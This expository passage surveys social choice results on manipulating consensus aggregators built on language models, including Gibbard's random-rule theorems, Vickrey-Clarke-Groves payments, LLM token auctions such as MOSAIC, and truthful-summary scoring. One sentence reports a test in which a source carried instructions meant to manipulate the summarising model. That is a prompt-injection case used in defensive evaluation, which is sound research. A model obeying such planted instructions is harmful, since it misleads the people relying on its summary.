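A statement could avoid yes-or-no answers by reporting how likely the group thinks each claim is. If yes counts as probability 1 and no as 0, averaging the answers in the table gives two-thirds for p, two-thirds for q and one-third for "p and q". These probabilities are coherent, so the paradox disappears. But averaging gives people a reason to exaggerate their probabilities, just as it does with positions on a scale.

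Dietrich and List (2023), in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*, consider groups that assign probabilities to more than a single claim and its negation, and to everything one can build from the claims using "and", "or" and "not". They prove that every rule that adopts the members' probabilities when they all agree is then either manipulable or dictatorial. Under a non-manipulable rule, the collective probability of each claim must depend only on people's probabilities for that claim. The only such rules that also respect agreement are weighted averages, and people can manipulate these by exaggerating unless one person has all the weight.

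For a single claim, the median of the reported probabilities is non-manipulable. For several claims, the medians can be incoherent. In the table, they are 1 for p, 1 for q and 0 for "p and q". If the group treats p and q as statistically independent, it can multiply their medians to get the probability of "p and q", so medians of 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.4. Nobody can move the group's probability for p or q closer to her own by misreporting, but a resident who cares mainly about the probability of "p and q" may still have a reason to misreport her probability for p or q.

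## Votes between two statements, random draws and sets of statements

A majority vote between two fixed outcomes is strategyproof, so organisers can avoid the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem by asking participants a single either-or question. For example, they could bring a finished draft to a town meeting and let residents vote on whether to adopt it or issue no statement. Requiring a two-thirds majority would also be strategyproof.

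The drawback is that residents have no say in the wording. If a model writes the draft from their submissions, the whole process again has many possible outcomes (every draft that could pass, plus no statement), so the theorem applies to the two stages together.

For example, five residents want charges of £0, £3, £3, £6 and £8. The model drafts a statement proposing the mean of the amounts they submit, and if the draft fails there is no charge. Each resident votes for the draft if its charge is closer than zero to the amount she wants. With honest submissions, the draft proposes £4 and passes by four to one. But if the first resident writes that she wants £20, the draft proposes £8. The two residents who want £3 now prefer no charge, and the draft fails by three to two. The first resident lied only in her submission, and all five voted honestly.

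The organisers could let one group of residents write submissions and another group vote. The voters would then have a dominant strategy, but the writers would not, since they would have to guess which drafts the voters would accept.

### Sampled text and lotteries

Language models usually draw tokens at random, so the outcome of an aggregator is a lottery over statements. Theorists usually assume that each participant has a utility for every statement and prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, the average of those utilities weighted by the statements' probabilities. A random rule is strategyproof if no false ballot can raise a participant's expected utility, whatever her utilities are and whatever the others do.

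In his 1977 paper, Gibbard proved that when participants submit rankings, every strategyproof random rule is a probability mixture of unilateral and duple rules. A rule is unilateral if only one person's ballot can affect the outcome, and duple if only two fixed outcomes can occur. In effect, a random draw that doesn't depend on the ballots decides either whose ballot to read or which two outcomes to vote on.

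Gibbard gives three examples: drawing a ballot from a hat and adopting its first choice, drawing two alternatives from a hat and letting a majority decide between them, and tossing a coin to choose between these two methods. He considers every mixture of this kind "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions".

The proof starts with a participant who ranks four statements A, B, C, D. Suppose she could raise the combined probability of A and B by swapping C and D on her ballot. She would gain from the swap if she valued A and B at almost 1 and the other two at almost 0. If the swap lowered the combined probability, someone whose true ranking was A, B, D, C would gain by making the reverse swap. So the combined probability of the statements at the top of her ballot can't depend on how she orders the rest, or on how she orders the top ones among themselves. Swapping two neighbouring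 statements can therefore only move probability between them. Gibbard then shows that the amount moved is the sum of a part that depends only on her own ranking and a part that depends only on how each participant ranks those two statements. Parts of the first kind make up the unilateral rules, and parts of the second kind make up the duple rules.

The result assumes that nobody is indifferent between outcomes, but people often don't care which of two paraphrases they get. Indifference allows other strategyproof rules. For example, a rule could always give one fixed person her favourite statement and, if she has several tied favourites, let a second person choose among them. But Gibbard points out that any such rule still coincides with a mixture of unilateral and duple rules whenever nobody is indifferent.

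Sampled text needs a version of the theorem that isn't about rankings. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) covers any game form with finitely many participants, actions and outcomes. It shows that if every participant has a dominant strategy whatever her utilities, the game form is again a mixture of unilateral and duple ones when restricted to a set of actions that includes a dominant strategy for each possible set of utilities. The theorem applies to an aggregator that samples its output, because a word limit on submissions and a length limit on statements make the numbers of possible submissions and statements finite.

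Letting people convey how strongly they feel, which prose can do and a ranking can't, doesn't help either. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) proves a previously unpublished theorem of Hylland's about rules that use participants' reported utilities. If such a rule is strategyproof and always picks a statement that everybody likes best when there is one, it must be a random dictatorship. Each participant then has a fixed probability of being the dictator, whose favourite statement wins. The paper finds other rules for people who can't perceive utility differences below some minimum size, but these approach random dictatorships as that minimum shrinks towards zero.

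### Why raising the temperature does not help

A model's temperature controls how randomly it samples. The model gives each possible token a score s and draws it with probability proportional to e^(s/T), where T is the temperature. At a low temperature it nearly always picks the token with the highest score, and at a high one the probabilities are more even. But each submission still affects the probabilities of all the statements at once, which can't happen under a strategyproof rule.

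For example, when one A supporter among the seven Borda count voters falsely ranked C above B, the totals for A, B and C went from 9, 10 and 2 to 9, 9 and 3. Suppose the rule instead draws the winner with probabilities proportional to e^(points/T), where T is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the false ballot raises A's chance from 27 to 50 per cent, while C's chance stays close to zero. At a temperature of 10, it raises A's chance only from 38.4 to 39.2 per cent, and C's from 19 to 22 per cent. If C is worth nothing to the voter, the false ballot then benefits her only if she values B less than about a quarter as much as A.

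At every temperature, the lie makes A more likely, so someone who cares about little except A has a reason to lie. That reason disappears only if all the statements are equally likely whatever people write. Randomness can shrink the gain from lying, which may be useful, but this is weaker than strategyproofness.

Barberà (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, shows that if a rule always returns a unanimous favourite and leaves only a limited amount to chance, it is either manipulable or dictatorial. Adding a little randomness to an ordinary voting rule is therefore not enough to avoid both problems.

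### Drawing one participant

An aggregator could implement a random dictatorship by drawing one submission and having the model write a statement for that person alone. The model must not read the other submissions. If it first drafted candidates from everyone's texts and then returned the drawn person's favourite, Ann could still influence the outcome when Ben was drawn, by mentioning or holding back ideas that he would like.

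Suppose Ann and Ben each value their own favourite statement at 1, the other's at 0 and a compromise at 0.8. If the rule picks Ann or Ben with equal probability and returns that person's favourite, each expects a utility of 0.5. The compromise would give each 0.8, but the rule never returns it because it is nobody's first choice.

Changing the odds doesn't solve this. If the draw picks Ann with probability α, her expected utility is α and Ben's is 1 − α. Both would prefer a compromise that she values above α and he values above 1 − α, and people may well have such utilities whatever α is. Gibbard uses this argument to prove that, with at least three outcomes, a strategyproof random rule that never returns a lottery when everybody would prefer a different one is an outright dictatorship.

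The problem gets worse as the group grows. Dutta and colleagues imagine 1,000 voters who each have a different favourite but share the same second choice. A random dictatorship gives that second choice no chance of winning, although it is the obvious candidate for common ground. They also cite their earlier result for outcomes that vary continuously in two or more dimensions, such as the size of a charge and the number of exemptions. Only random dictatorships are then strategyproof and respect unanimity, even if everyone's preferences are continuous and strictly convex with a single peak.

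Lederer (2025) notes in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* that only one rule for ranked ballots is strategyproof, unanimous and anonymous, meaning that it treats all participants alike. That rule is the random dictatorship in which each participant has an equal chance of being drawn. It has some appeal for a long series of decisions, since a view held by 60 per cent of residents wins about 60 per cent of the time. For a single statement, if 99 residents out of 100 agree, there is still a 1 per cent chance that the rule picks a statement that all 99 may like least.

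### Drawing two statements

The other method that remains strategyproof is to draw two statements at random from a fixed pool and hold a majority vote between them. Voters can't gain by misreporting their preference because each vote has only two possible outcomes and the ballots don't affect which statements are drawn.

This method can return a compromise. If the pool contains Ann's favourite, Ben's favourite and the compromise, every vote between two of them is a one-to-one tie. If a coin toss settles ties, each statement wins a third of the time, so Ann and Ben each expect 0.6. This is more than the 0.5 they expect from the random dictatorship, but less than the 0.8 they would both get from the compromise.

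When there are more statements, the method often fails to select a clear winner. Suppose the pool contains five statements, one of which would beat each of the others in a majority vote. There are ten possible pairs and the best statement is in four of them, so it wins with probability 0.4, even if every resident ranks it first. If majority votes would put all five in a clear order, the others win with probabilities 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. With 16 candidates, the number that the Habermas Machine drafts, the best statement would win one time in eight.

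The pool must also come from outside the group of voters. Suppose four of the five statements are fixed and the fifth is whatever one resident describes as her favourite. She likes S best, T second best and the four fixed statements least. She expects S to lose to all four and T to beat them all. If she honestly proposes S, it never wins. If she presents T as her favourite, T wins with probability 0.4, and each fixed statement's probability of winning is 0.1 lower than if she had proposed S. But if she has misjudged the other residents, proposing S might have been better, so she has no dominant strategy.

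Organisers could take the pool from another town's exercise, from a panel that doesn't vote, or from a language model that sees the question but no submissions. The pool would then include the residents' ideas only if someone else happened to have them too.

### Weaker standards

Gibbard's version of strategyproofness requires that nobody has a reason to lie, whatever their utilities. Lederer asks which rules become possible if this must hold only for people with certain utilities. One of his rules always returns a statement that all but k participants rank first. If there is no such statement, the rule acts as a random dictatorship in which each participant has an equal chance of being drawn.

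Suppose k = 1 and there are ten residents. Eight rank B first, Ann ranks A first and the other resident ranks C first. If Ann votes honestly, A and C each have a 10 per cent chance of winning and B has an 80 per cent chance. If she falsely ranks B first, B wins for certain. If C is her last choice, she gains by lying when she prefers A to B by less than she prefers B to C. In general, people have no reason to lie under this rule if they prefer their first choice to their second by at least k times as much as they prefer their second to their last.

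This suits people who care almost exclusively about their favourite, but not those who would be nearly as happy with a compromise, whose views matter most in a consensus exercise. Lederer also proves that this problem extends beyond his rule. Suppose participants may value their first choice at 1, their second at 0.99 and their third at 0, and a rule never returns a statement when everyone prefers another. If none of these participants can gain by lying, the rule can't guarantee more than about a 62 per cent chance for a statement that 60 out of 100 people rank first.

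He also showed that adding randomness can't make the Schulze method strategyproof. With at least four statements, a random rule that returns the statement that beats every other one whenever there is one isn't strategyproof for any set of utilities that meets mild symmetry conditions. This is true even if everyone with the same ranking has the same utilities.

Brandt and Lederer (2024), in *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, weaken the standard in another way. They count a manipulation as successful only if it would benefit everyone with the manipulator's ranking, whatever their utilities. Some weakly strategyproof rules always return a statement that beats every other one whenever one exists, and some never return a statement when everyone prefers another. Known results show that a weakly strategyproof rule cannot have both properties if it gives all its possible winners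 equal chances or depends only on pairwise comparisons. This standard seems too weak for a consensus exercise, because Ann knows how much she likes the compromise and would still have reason to tell a lie that benefits only people with utilities like hers.

### Blair and Larson's lottery

Blair and Larson use randomness to make an aggregator fair. Their system represents each participant by a language model that is prompted with her opinion and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of a complete statement's tokens gives the probability that her model would write it, which the system uses as her utility. In a toy example about energy policy, one participant wants solar power and the other wants nuclear. A statement recommending clean energy "with a diverse portfolio" gives them utilities of 0.56 and 0.63, and "go nuclear" gives them 0.2 and 0.6.

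The system then looks for the lottery over complete statements that maximises Nash welfare, the product of everyone's expected utilities. It generates text from this lottery one token at a time. Each token's probability is the total probability of the statements that begin with the text so far followed by that token, divided by the total probability of all statements that begin with the text so far. If Ann and Ben's utilities are 1, 0.8 and 0 as before, this lottery always returns the compromise, which gives a product of 0.64, compared with 0.25 for an even chance of either favourite.

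Such a lottery is in the ex-ante core, which is a stability property. Each group controls a share of the probability equal to its share of the participants. A lottery is in the core if no group can use only its own share to give all its members at least their current expected utility and at least one of them more. Ann alone could secure her favourite with probability one half, which is worth 0.5 to her, so she has no reason to leave the compromise, which gives her 0.8.

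In a simulation with three possible tokens at each of four steps, no group could improve on the Nash lottery in this way, however polarised the simulated participants were. When the system chose the statement with the highest total utility, or drew from all statements with equal probability, groups could gain more by leaving as polarisation increased. There are too many realistic statements to list, so Blair and Larson suggest having the system choose tokens in blocks. The lottery is then stable relative to the statements that remain, but they prove that this restriction can reduce Nash welfare by an unlimited amount.

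For a single statement, Blair and Larson drop the lottery and search for text that is as unsurprising as possible under the least satisfied participant's model. Their best search method had an average surprise score of 2.87 on three questions from the Habermas Machine data, where lower is better. Picking the best of four samples averaged 6.35, a version of the Habermas Machine using the same language model averaged 9.67, and the original averaged 15.69. This comparison favours the search, which optimised the measure used to judge it, and the original machine's statements came from a different model. The measure also tracks human opinion only loosely. Among 42 people who each rated five statements on abortion, the model's probabilities correlated more strongly with the ratings when it was given more of each person's opinion, but Blair and Larson call the correlation "still somewhat low".

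The core guarantee doesn't protect against misreporting, because it takes the participants' utilities as given. Suppose Ann writes as though the compromise were worth only 0.25 to her. The Nash lottery then gives her favourite a probability of one third and the compromise two thirds. Her true expected utility rises from 0.8 to about 0.87, while Ben's falls to about 0.53. The lottery is still in the core for both the reported and the true utilities. Ann misreports only the strength of her preferences and keeps her ranking of the statements the same. If Ben does the same, the lottery drops the compromise and picks each favourite half the time, so each of them gets an expected utility of 0.5, as under a random dictatorship.

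Hylland's theorem implies that examples like this must exist. The Nash lottery is certain to pick a statement that is everyone's favourite, and it isn't a random dictatorship, so it can't be strategyproof for all utilities.

### Several statements at once

An aggregator could return several statements instead of choosing one at random, and leave the final choice to the council. Duggan and Schwartz (2000), in *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs*, study rules that return sets of outcomes. Participants may disagree about which member of the set will win, so it is less clear when someone gains by changing the set. Duggan and Schwartz count a rule as manipulable only if a participant could gain whatever probabilities she attached to the members of each set. They show that, for finite sets, this condition holds exactly when either an extreme optimist, who judges a set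 by the member she likes best, or an extreme pessimist, who judges it by the one she likes least, could gain.

Even by this demanding test, with at least three possible statements, every rule is manipulable if it meets three conditions:

- Every statement is in the chosen set for some combination of ballots.
- No participant always gets her favourite as the only member of the set.
- The rule returns a single statement when everyone submits the same ranking, and still does so if one participant swaps the top two.

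Without the last condition, an aggregator could trivially avoid manipulation by returning every statement that somebody ranks first, which would in effect publish everyone's opinion. An optimist would then always have her favourite in the set, and a pessimist couldn't remove the favourites of others.

Systems that return a short slate, such as the one by Fish and colleagues, try to represent large groups in proportion to their size. Participants may reasonably judge a slate as optimists do, by the statement they like best, since each needs only one that represents her view. The Duggan-Schwartz theorem doesn't settle whether such participants can manipulate the result, because it requires that pessimists be unable to manipulate it too. But proportionality creates a separate problem, and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies to it.

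Suppose eight residents are choosing a slate of two statements, and the rule includes any statement that at least half of them rank first. Four residents rank "no charge" first, so it must be on the slate. The other four rank it last, so they care about which statement gets the second place. If all four share a favourite, it must get that place, so any statement except "no charge" can win it. If there are at least three such statements, the four residents are holding an ordinary election to which the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies. If the rule treats all residents alike, none of the four is a dictator, so one of them can sometimes gain by misreporting. Longer slates have the same problem, because large enough groups can fill every place but one.

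People who care about more than one statement on the slate have a further reason to misreport. Suppose the rule first picks the statement with the most supporters, then gives those supporters only half a vote each in choosing the second. Ann and three other residents support X, Ann and a fifth resident support Y, and two more support Z. X takes first place, and Z beats Y for second by 2 votes to 1.5. If Ann hides her support for X, it still comes first with three supporters, but she now has a full vote for Y. Y ties with Z at two votes and wins an alphabetical tie-break, so Ann gets both statements she supports.

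### Rankings of statements

An aggregator could also return a ranking of its candidate statements, from most to least widely acceptable. Participants might have less to gain by lying about a full ranking than about a single winner, but testing this requires knowing how a participant compares two collective rankings. Eberl and Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, assume that she prefers the one that orders fewer pairs of statements differently from her own.

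The best-known rule of this kind, the Kemeny rule, returns the ranking with the fewest such disagreements in total. Eberl and Lederer give an example in which five voters rank four alternatives as ABCD, CDAB, DBAC, BCDA and ADCB. The Kemeny rule returns DABC, which disagrees with the fourth voter on four pairs. If she submits CBDA instead, the rule returns CDAB, which disagrees with her true ranking on only three.

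Their main theorem covers rules that treat all participants alike and always place one statement above another if everybody does. No such rule is strategyproof if there are at least five statements and an even number of participants, or exactly four statements and a number of participants divisible by four. For two participants and five statements, they wrote the requirements as a logical formula with more than 59 million clauses and used a computer to show, in under a minute, that nothing satisfies it. They also used a computer to prove the case of four participants and four statements, then extended both cases to larger ones by induction. The shortest human-readable proof they could extract takes more than 20 pages, so they checked the whole theorem with the proof assistant Isabelle.

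The exceptions are relevant to small groups. With three statements or fewer, the Kemeny rule is strategyproof if it breaks ties suitably. Lederer (2026) reports in an extended version of the paper that strategyproof rules of the required kind also exist for four statements and three or five participants. However, these four-statement rules don't always return the majority's ranking when the majority comparisons form a ranking. A second theorem shows that no strategyproof rule does so with at least four statements and at least nine participants, though it doesn't cover groups of 10, 12, 14 or 16. For four statements, a computer search extended this result to every group of three or more participants.

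The extended version also measures how much a participant can gain by lying. It compares the number of pairs of statements on which the collective ranking agrees with her before and after the lie. With five statements, there are ten pairs. In the worst case for the Kemeny rule, a lie multiplies the number of agreements by between five and ten. The Minimal Compromise rule, which orders statements by the worst rank that anyone gives them, limits this factor to three.

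## Paying participants to be truthful

An aggregator that can charge or pay participants can be strategyproof without a dictator, however many statements it can return. Each outcome then consists of one statement and a payment to or from each participant. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out because it assumes that people might rank outcomes in any order, and hardly anyone would rather pay more for the same statement.

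Economists usually go further and assume that preferences are quasi-linear. This means that each participant can put a value in pounds on every statement, and her satisfaction is the value of the winning statement minus what she pays. If she would pay £4 to get one statement instead of another, she would pay it however much money she had left. Money then adds to everyone's satisfaction in the same way, which excludes most of the preference orderings that the theorem requires.

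### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule

The best-known rule for quasi-linear preferences is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, named after the three economists who developed it. In the form that Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, attributes to Clarke, each participant j reports a value vⱼ(s) for every statement s. The rule picks the statement s* with the highest total and charges participant i

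paymentᵢ = maxₛ Σ vⱼ(s) − Σ vⱼ(s*)

where both sums leave out participant i. The first term is the most that the others could have had without her, and the second is what they actually get. She therefore pays for whatever her participation costs them.

Suppose the town is choosing between X (a charge that everyone pays), Y (a charge with exemptions) and Z (no charge), and three residents value these in pounds as follows:

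| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Cara | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 13 | 18 | 13 |

Y wins with a total value of £18. Without Ann, Z would have won and been worth £13 to Ben and Cara. Y is worth £12 to them, so Ann pays the £1 difference. Without Ben, X would have won and been worth £13 to Ann and Cara. Y is worth £11 to them, so Ben pays £2. Y would have won without Cara too, so she pays nothing.

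Ann's net gain is £6 − £1 = £5. She could make X win by claiming that it is worth more than £15 to her. But X gives Ben and Cara £3, which is £10 less than they would get from Z, so she would pay £10. X is worth exactly £10 to her, so her net gain would fall to zero.

No other lie would help her either. Her net gain is her true value for the winning statement, plus the others' reported values for it, minus a term that she can't influence. So she wants the statement with the highest total of her true value and the others' reported values, and the rule picks that statement if she tells the truth.

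To use this rule with free text, a model would have to estimate from each submission how much its author values each candidate. Participants could correct the estimates, as under the median. But the list of candidates must not depend on the submissions. If the generator drafted Z only because Ann mentioned it, she could save £1 by leaving it out. Y would still win, and she would no longer have to pay for denying Ben and Cara a statement that was better for them.

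Payments can't make every rule strategyproof. Novikov reports a theorem by Roberts that applies when there are at least three statements and people may value them in any way. If a rule can select any of the statements and payments make it strategyproof, it must choose the statement with the highest weighted sum of participants' values plus a constant for that statement. The designer may choose the weights and constants, but no payments would make the Schulze method, which ignores how strongly people feel, or a rule that always favours the least satisfied participant strategyproof.

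### What the payments cost

Quasi-linearity is least plausible for people with little money. Suppose Ben can spend only £1. The rule charges him £2 whenever Y wins, however he words his submission, so he does best to pretend he has no preference. X then wins and he pays nothing, although X is the statement he likes least. A budget limit like Ben's is enough to make the standard payments fail, even though *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) extends Roberts' theorem to a wider class of preferences, which it calls parallel domains.

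Groups can also cheat the rule. If Ann and Cara both claim that X is worth £100 to them, X wins and neither pays anything, because either claim alone would have been enough for X to win. Compared with the honest outcome, Ann gains £5 and Cara loses £2, so Ann can give Cara £3 and both end up better off. Ann could do this alone if she could submit under two names.

The three residents pay £3 in total, and the organisers can't share it equally among them without giving them a reason to lie. If everyone were honest, each resident would get £1 back. But if Ann claimed that X was worth £14 to her, Y would still win and she would still pay £1, while Ben's payment would rise to £6 and Cara's to £1, so each refund would be £2.67. Novikov notes that these payments do not balance in general. Other payments do balance if honesty only has to be best on average, given what people believe about one another,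 but then participation generally can't be made voluntary as well.

The most serious objection to using this rule in a public consultation is probably that it measures opinions in pounds. If Ann were richer and would pay three times as much for each statement, X would beat Y by £33 to £30, even though nobody had changed their mind about the charge. Using artificial credits instead of money would avoid this, but credits that people can't use for anything else don't deter exaggeration, because Ann would lose nothing by spending ten of them to get X.

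### Auctions for generated text

These objections matter less in advertising, where people expect to pay for influence, and most payment schemes for language models come from that field. In *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023) designed a token auction in which several advertisers write a text together. Each advertiser submits a bid and has a language model that writes the text the advertiser would like. To choose each token, the auction averages the models' probabilities, weighted by the advertisers' bids, and draws from the result. In a demonstration with two advertisers, changing the bids gradually shifted the text from an advertisement for one to an advertisement for the other, with a joint advertisement in between.

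An advertiser pays only when its bid changes which token is picked. Suppose Ann and Ben each bid £1, and a token has a probability of 0.8 in Ann's model and 0.2 in Ben's, so the average is 0.5. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token if the number is below the average. If the number is 0.1, the token would have been picked even if Ann had bid nothing, so she pays nothing. If it is 0.4, she needed to bid at least 50p, so she pays 50p. If it is 0.7, the token is not picked and she pays nothing.

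The design assumes that the auctioneer knows every advertiser's model and that advertisers can misreport only their bids. A consensus aggregator can't assume this, because it has to infer what people want from what they choose to write. If Ann could submit a false model that gives the token a probability of 1, the average would rise to 0.6, and she would expect to pay about 15p. With her real model, she would have to bid £2 to get the same average, and she would expect to pay about 26p. Dütting and colleagues also note that their auction weights people by their bids, whereas comparable methods that combine budget proposals without charging anyone weight everyone equally.

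In *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024) make the same criticism about misreported models. They add that an advertiser may pay for most of a sentence and then see a single word such as "not" reverse its meaning. Their mechanism, MOSAIC, auctions complete replies instead.

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule cannot be used here because it requires finding the best of all possible texts, which no computer can do. If the search is imperfect, honesty may no longer be a participant's best strategy. For example, suppose Ben values text Y at £7, but the search overlooks Y unless somebody values it at £8 or more, and a tie between X and Z goes to X. If everyone reports honestly, X wins and Ben gets nothing. If he claims that Y is worth £8 to him, Y wins, he pays £2, and he is £5 better off.

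MOSAIC avoids the search. A language model drafts some candidate replies, and each advertiser reports a value for every one. The mechanism then draws a reply with probability proportional to w × e^(total value/τ). The factor w favours replies that an ordinary chatbot would be likely to give, and τ works like a temperature. Without payments, a rule like this rewards exaggeration at every temperature, as the Borda example showed. To calculate the payment, let vⱼ be an advertiser's reported value for reply j and oⱼ the total of the others' values, and define

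G(v) = τ log Σⱼ wⱼ e^((vⱼ + oⱼ)/τ)

The advertiser pays the expected value of the reply according to its own report, minus G evaluated at that report, plus an amount that doesn't depend on its report. Leaving that amount aside, an advertiser that honestly reports its values v has an expected net gain of G(v). If it reports v′ instead, its expected net gain is G(v′) + Σⱼ pⱼ(vⱼ − v′ⱼ), where pⱼ is the probability of reply j under the false report. These probabilities are the slopes of G at v′, so the expression is the height at v of the tangent to G at v′. Because G is convex, it never falls below its tangents, so the false report can't give more than G(v).

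This works for any list of candidates, however incomplete. If the three residents used MOSAIC with τ = £1 and equal factors w, Y would win 98.7 per cent of the time and Ann would pay about £1.29 on average. Her net gain would be about £4.70, slightly less than the £5 she gets under the exact rule. In 1,250 test runs with two advertisers, drafting 20 candidates brought the result close to an estimate of the ideal one.

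However, the proof takes the list of candidates as given. Each advertiser writes a short description of itself for the drafting model, and Soumalias and colleagues suggest that these descriptions should be easy to verify. "Sells musical instruments" is easy to verify, but a resident's ideas about exemptions are not facts of that kind. The mechanism also can't guarantee that everyone gains by taking part, or that people who stay out are unaffected, because everybody gets the same reply.

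### Paying for information

A submission can contain information as well as preferences. One resident may know that the last bus leaves before the hospital's late shift ends, and another may know what her neighbours think of the charge. Organisers can reward people for providing such information accurately, but this is a different task from making it safe for them to reveal their preferences.

*Natural Language Mechanisms via Self-Resolution with Foundation Models* (Della Penna, 2024) proposes a mechanism in which a language model reads free-text reports, chooses an outcome and sets each participant's payment. The mechanism works if two conditions hold. First, the model represents the world accurately enough that, given honest reports, it chooses an outcome close to the best possible one. Second, participants' information overlaps enough that either the model can detect when a false report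 is inconsistent with the others' honest ones, or a false report makes the model's forecasts less accurate on average. The mechanism then pays participants for consistency or for accurate forecasts.

In Della Penna's example, the answer to a question is "yes" if exactly one of two facts is true. Three players each have a clue about the first fact, three others each have a clue about the second, and each clue is right two-thirds of the time. A single clue reveals nothing about the answer, so no player has a reason to trade in a prediction market on it. A model that reads all six reports can take the majority view on each fact and combine the two, which gives the right answer about 62 per cent of the time.

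This doesn't conflict with the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, because Della Penna assumes that participants care only about their payments, not the outcome. Under that assumption, honesty is the best reply if everyone else is honest, but it still isn't a dominant strategy.

Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, apply a similar idea to web pages that a search engine summarises. The reward is inclusion in the summary rather than money. To judge a page, a model summarises the other pages and splits that summary into separate claims, so the page's author can't choose the claims. A model then labels each page as supporting, contradicting or not addressing each claim. The page's score is the rate at which its labels match other pages' labels on the same claim, minus the rate at which its label on one claim matches their labels on a different claim. The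 final summary uses only pages whose scores exceed a threshold.

The subtraction prevents people from earning a good score by always giving the same answer. Suppose half the claims are true, and every page covers all of them and is right 80 per cent of the time. Two pages agree about the same claim 68 per cent of the time, but their answers to different claims match 50 per cent of the time, so the expected score is 0.18. An author who reversed a quarter of her answers at random would expect 0.09, and one who supported every claim would expect zero.

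Jiang and colleagues prove that, as the number of claims grows, honest research becomes at least as good for an author as any other strategy, and strictly better than any that ignores the evidence. With a suitable threshold, it also becomes strictly better than reversing more than a small fraction of one's answers. The proof assumes that errors on different pages are independent and that the other pages are informative on average. If the other pages were mostly wrong, authors would score higher by contradicting the truth.

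They tested the method on questions with seven sources each. Two of the sources were unreliable, and one of those contained instructions meant to manipulate the model. The table gives the percentage of summaries with the correct answer on two sets of questions:

| Method | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 25.1 | 15.6 |
| Telling the model to use majority claims | 27.5 | 30.2 |
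| Removing claims without majority support | 38.6 | 38.4 |
| Scoring sources by informative agreement | 72.3 | 77.1 |

In another test, four sources that contradicted every claim received scores close to zero, whereas simple majority scoring rewarded them. When the researchers made an honest source reverse more and more of its answers, its score fell steadily.

These results are encouraging for factual claims, such as how many people drive into the town centre, but they carry over less well to opinions. A resident with an unusual view of the charge may honestly disagree with everyone else, and a score based on agreement would give her a reason to hide that view. The model also assumes that authors want their pages to appear, whatever the summary says. The shopkeeper who fears losing customers because of the charge may prefer to lie about its effects and be left out, if that makes the statement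 less favourable to the charge.

### When people care about the decision

Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Mechanism Design*, study participants who have both information and preferences. In their main example, adapted to the town, two residents advise on the size of the charge. Each knows something about ω, the charge that would clear the traffic, and wants a charge of ω plus some personal bias. The best compromise is the best estimate of ω plus the average of the two biases. The researchers prove that no payments based only on the residents' reports can make honesty each resident's best choice when the other is honest. The payments needed to make it safe to reveal a bias are incompatible with those needed to make it safe to reveal information.

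The organisers have a solution if they can observe ω after the decision and base the payments on it. On average, each resident then pays a quarter of the squared difference between the biases and receives the square of the amount by which her information changed the estimate. For example, if the biases are £2 and £0 and her information moves the estimate by £3, she pays £1 and receives £9. A trial of the charge might reveal something close to ω, but no later measurement will settle a disagreement about whether the charge is fair.

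Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, asks how strong the incentive for honesty must be when participants care about the decision. The proposed design, called settlement factorization, lets every report influence the decision but pays each adviser according to a label that her own report shouldn't affect. The label might be a later traffic count, an independent audit or a summary of the other advisers' reports. If the others are honest, honesty is her best reply whenever

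m > D + 2Lε

The terms are as follows:

- m is the truthful margin, the smallest expected payment that she would lose by giving a false report if her report had no influence on the label.
- D is her interest in the decision, the most she could expect to gain from the way a false report changes it.
- L is label sensitivity, which measures how much the payment can change when the label changes. If payments range from £0 to £20, L is at most £20.
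- ε is leakage, the greatest difference that her report or a biased evaluator can make to the probability of any result for the label.

The factor of two arises because leakage can lower the payment for an honest report by up to Lε and raise the payment for a false one by up to Lε. Both happen if the evaluator is biased towards a certain answer, since it then underpays people who honestly disagree and overpays people who give that answer.

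Suppose the margin is £5, L is £20 and leakage is 0.05. Leakage then costs at most £2, so the payments are enough to keep anyone honest whose interest in the decision is below £3. A shopkeeper who could expect to gain £40 by misleading the council is above that limit. Multiplying all payments by 14 would raise the margin to £70 and the cost of leakage to £28, leaving £42, which is enough to keep her honest. But if leakage were 0.15, it would cost £6, more than the margin. Both amounts grow in proportion to the payments, so no increase would satisfy the condition, and larger payments could make cheating more profitable.

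In that case, organisers have to reduce the leakage. They can pay some randomly chosen advisers according to a cleaner but more expensive label, as long as nobody can predict who will be chosen. With leakage of 0.15 and a £2 interest in the decision, they would have to do this more than half the time. They could also limit leakage in advance with differential privacy, which caps how much any one report can change the probability of any result.

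According to the same paper, paying everyone based on the model's shared answer gives people in a large group little reason to be truthful. A single false report hardly ever changes that answer, so a person who lies can expect to lose almost nothing. If 21 people have a clue about each fact in the earlier example, the expected loss from lying is at most about 5 per cent of the difference between the highest and lowest payments. With 101 people, it is at most about 0.02 per cent. If organisers instead pay each person for agreeing with the majority of the others who have clues about the same fact, the expected loss approaches a third of that difference as the group grows. This protection fails if one person submits under several names, because her own reports then help to set the majority answer that determines her payment.

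## Limiting how much a participant can gain

Organisers who can't or won't pay participants could settle for an approximately strategyproof rule, under which no participant can gain more than a small stated amount by misreporting, whatever the others do. To make these amounts comparable, each participant's utility is scaled from 0 for the worst statement to 1 for the best. A limit of 0.01 then means that no lie can gain a participant more than a hundredth of that range.

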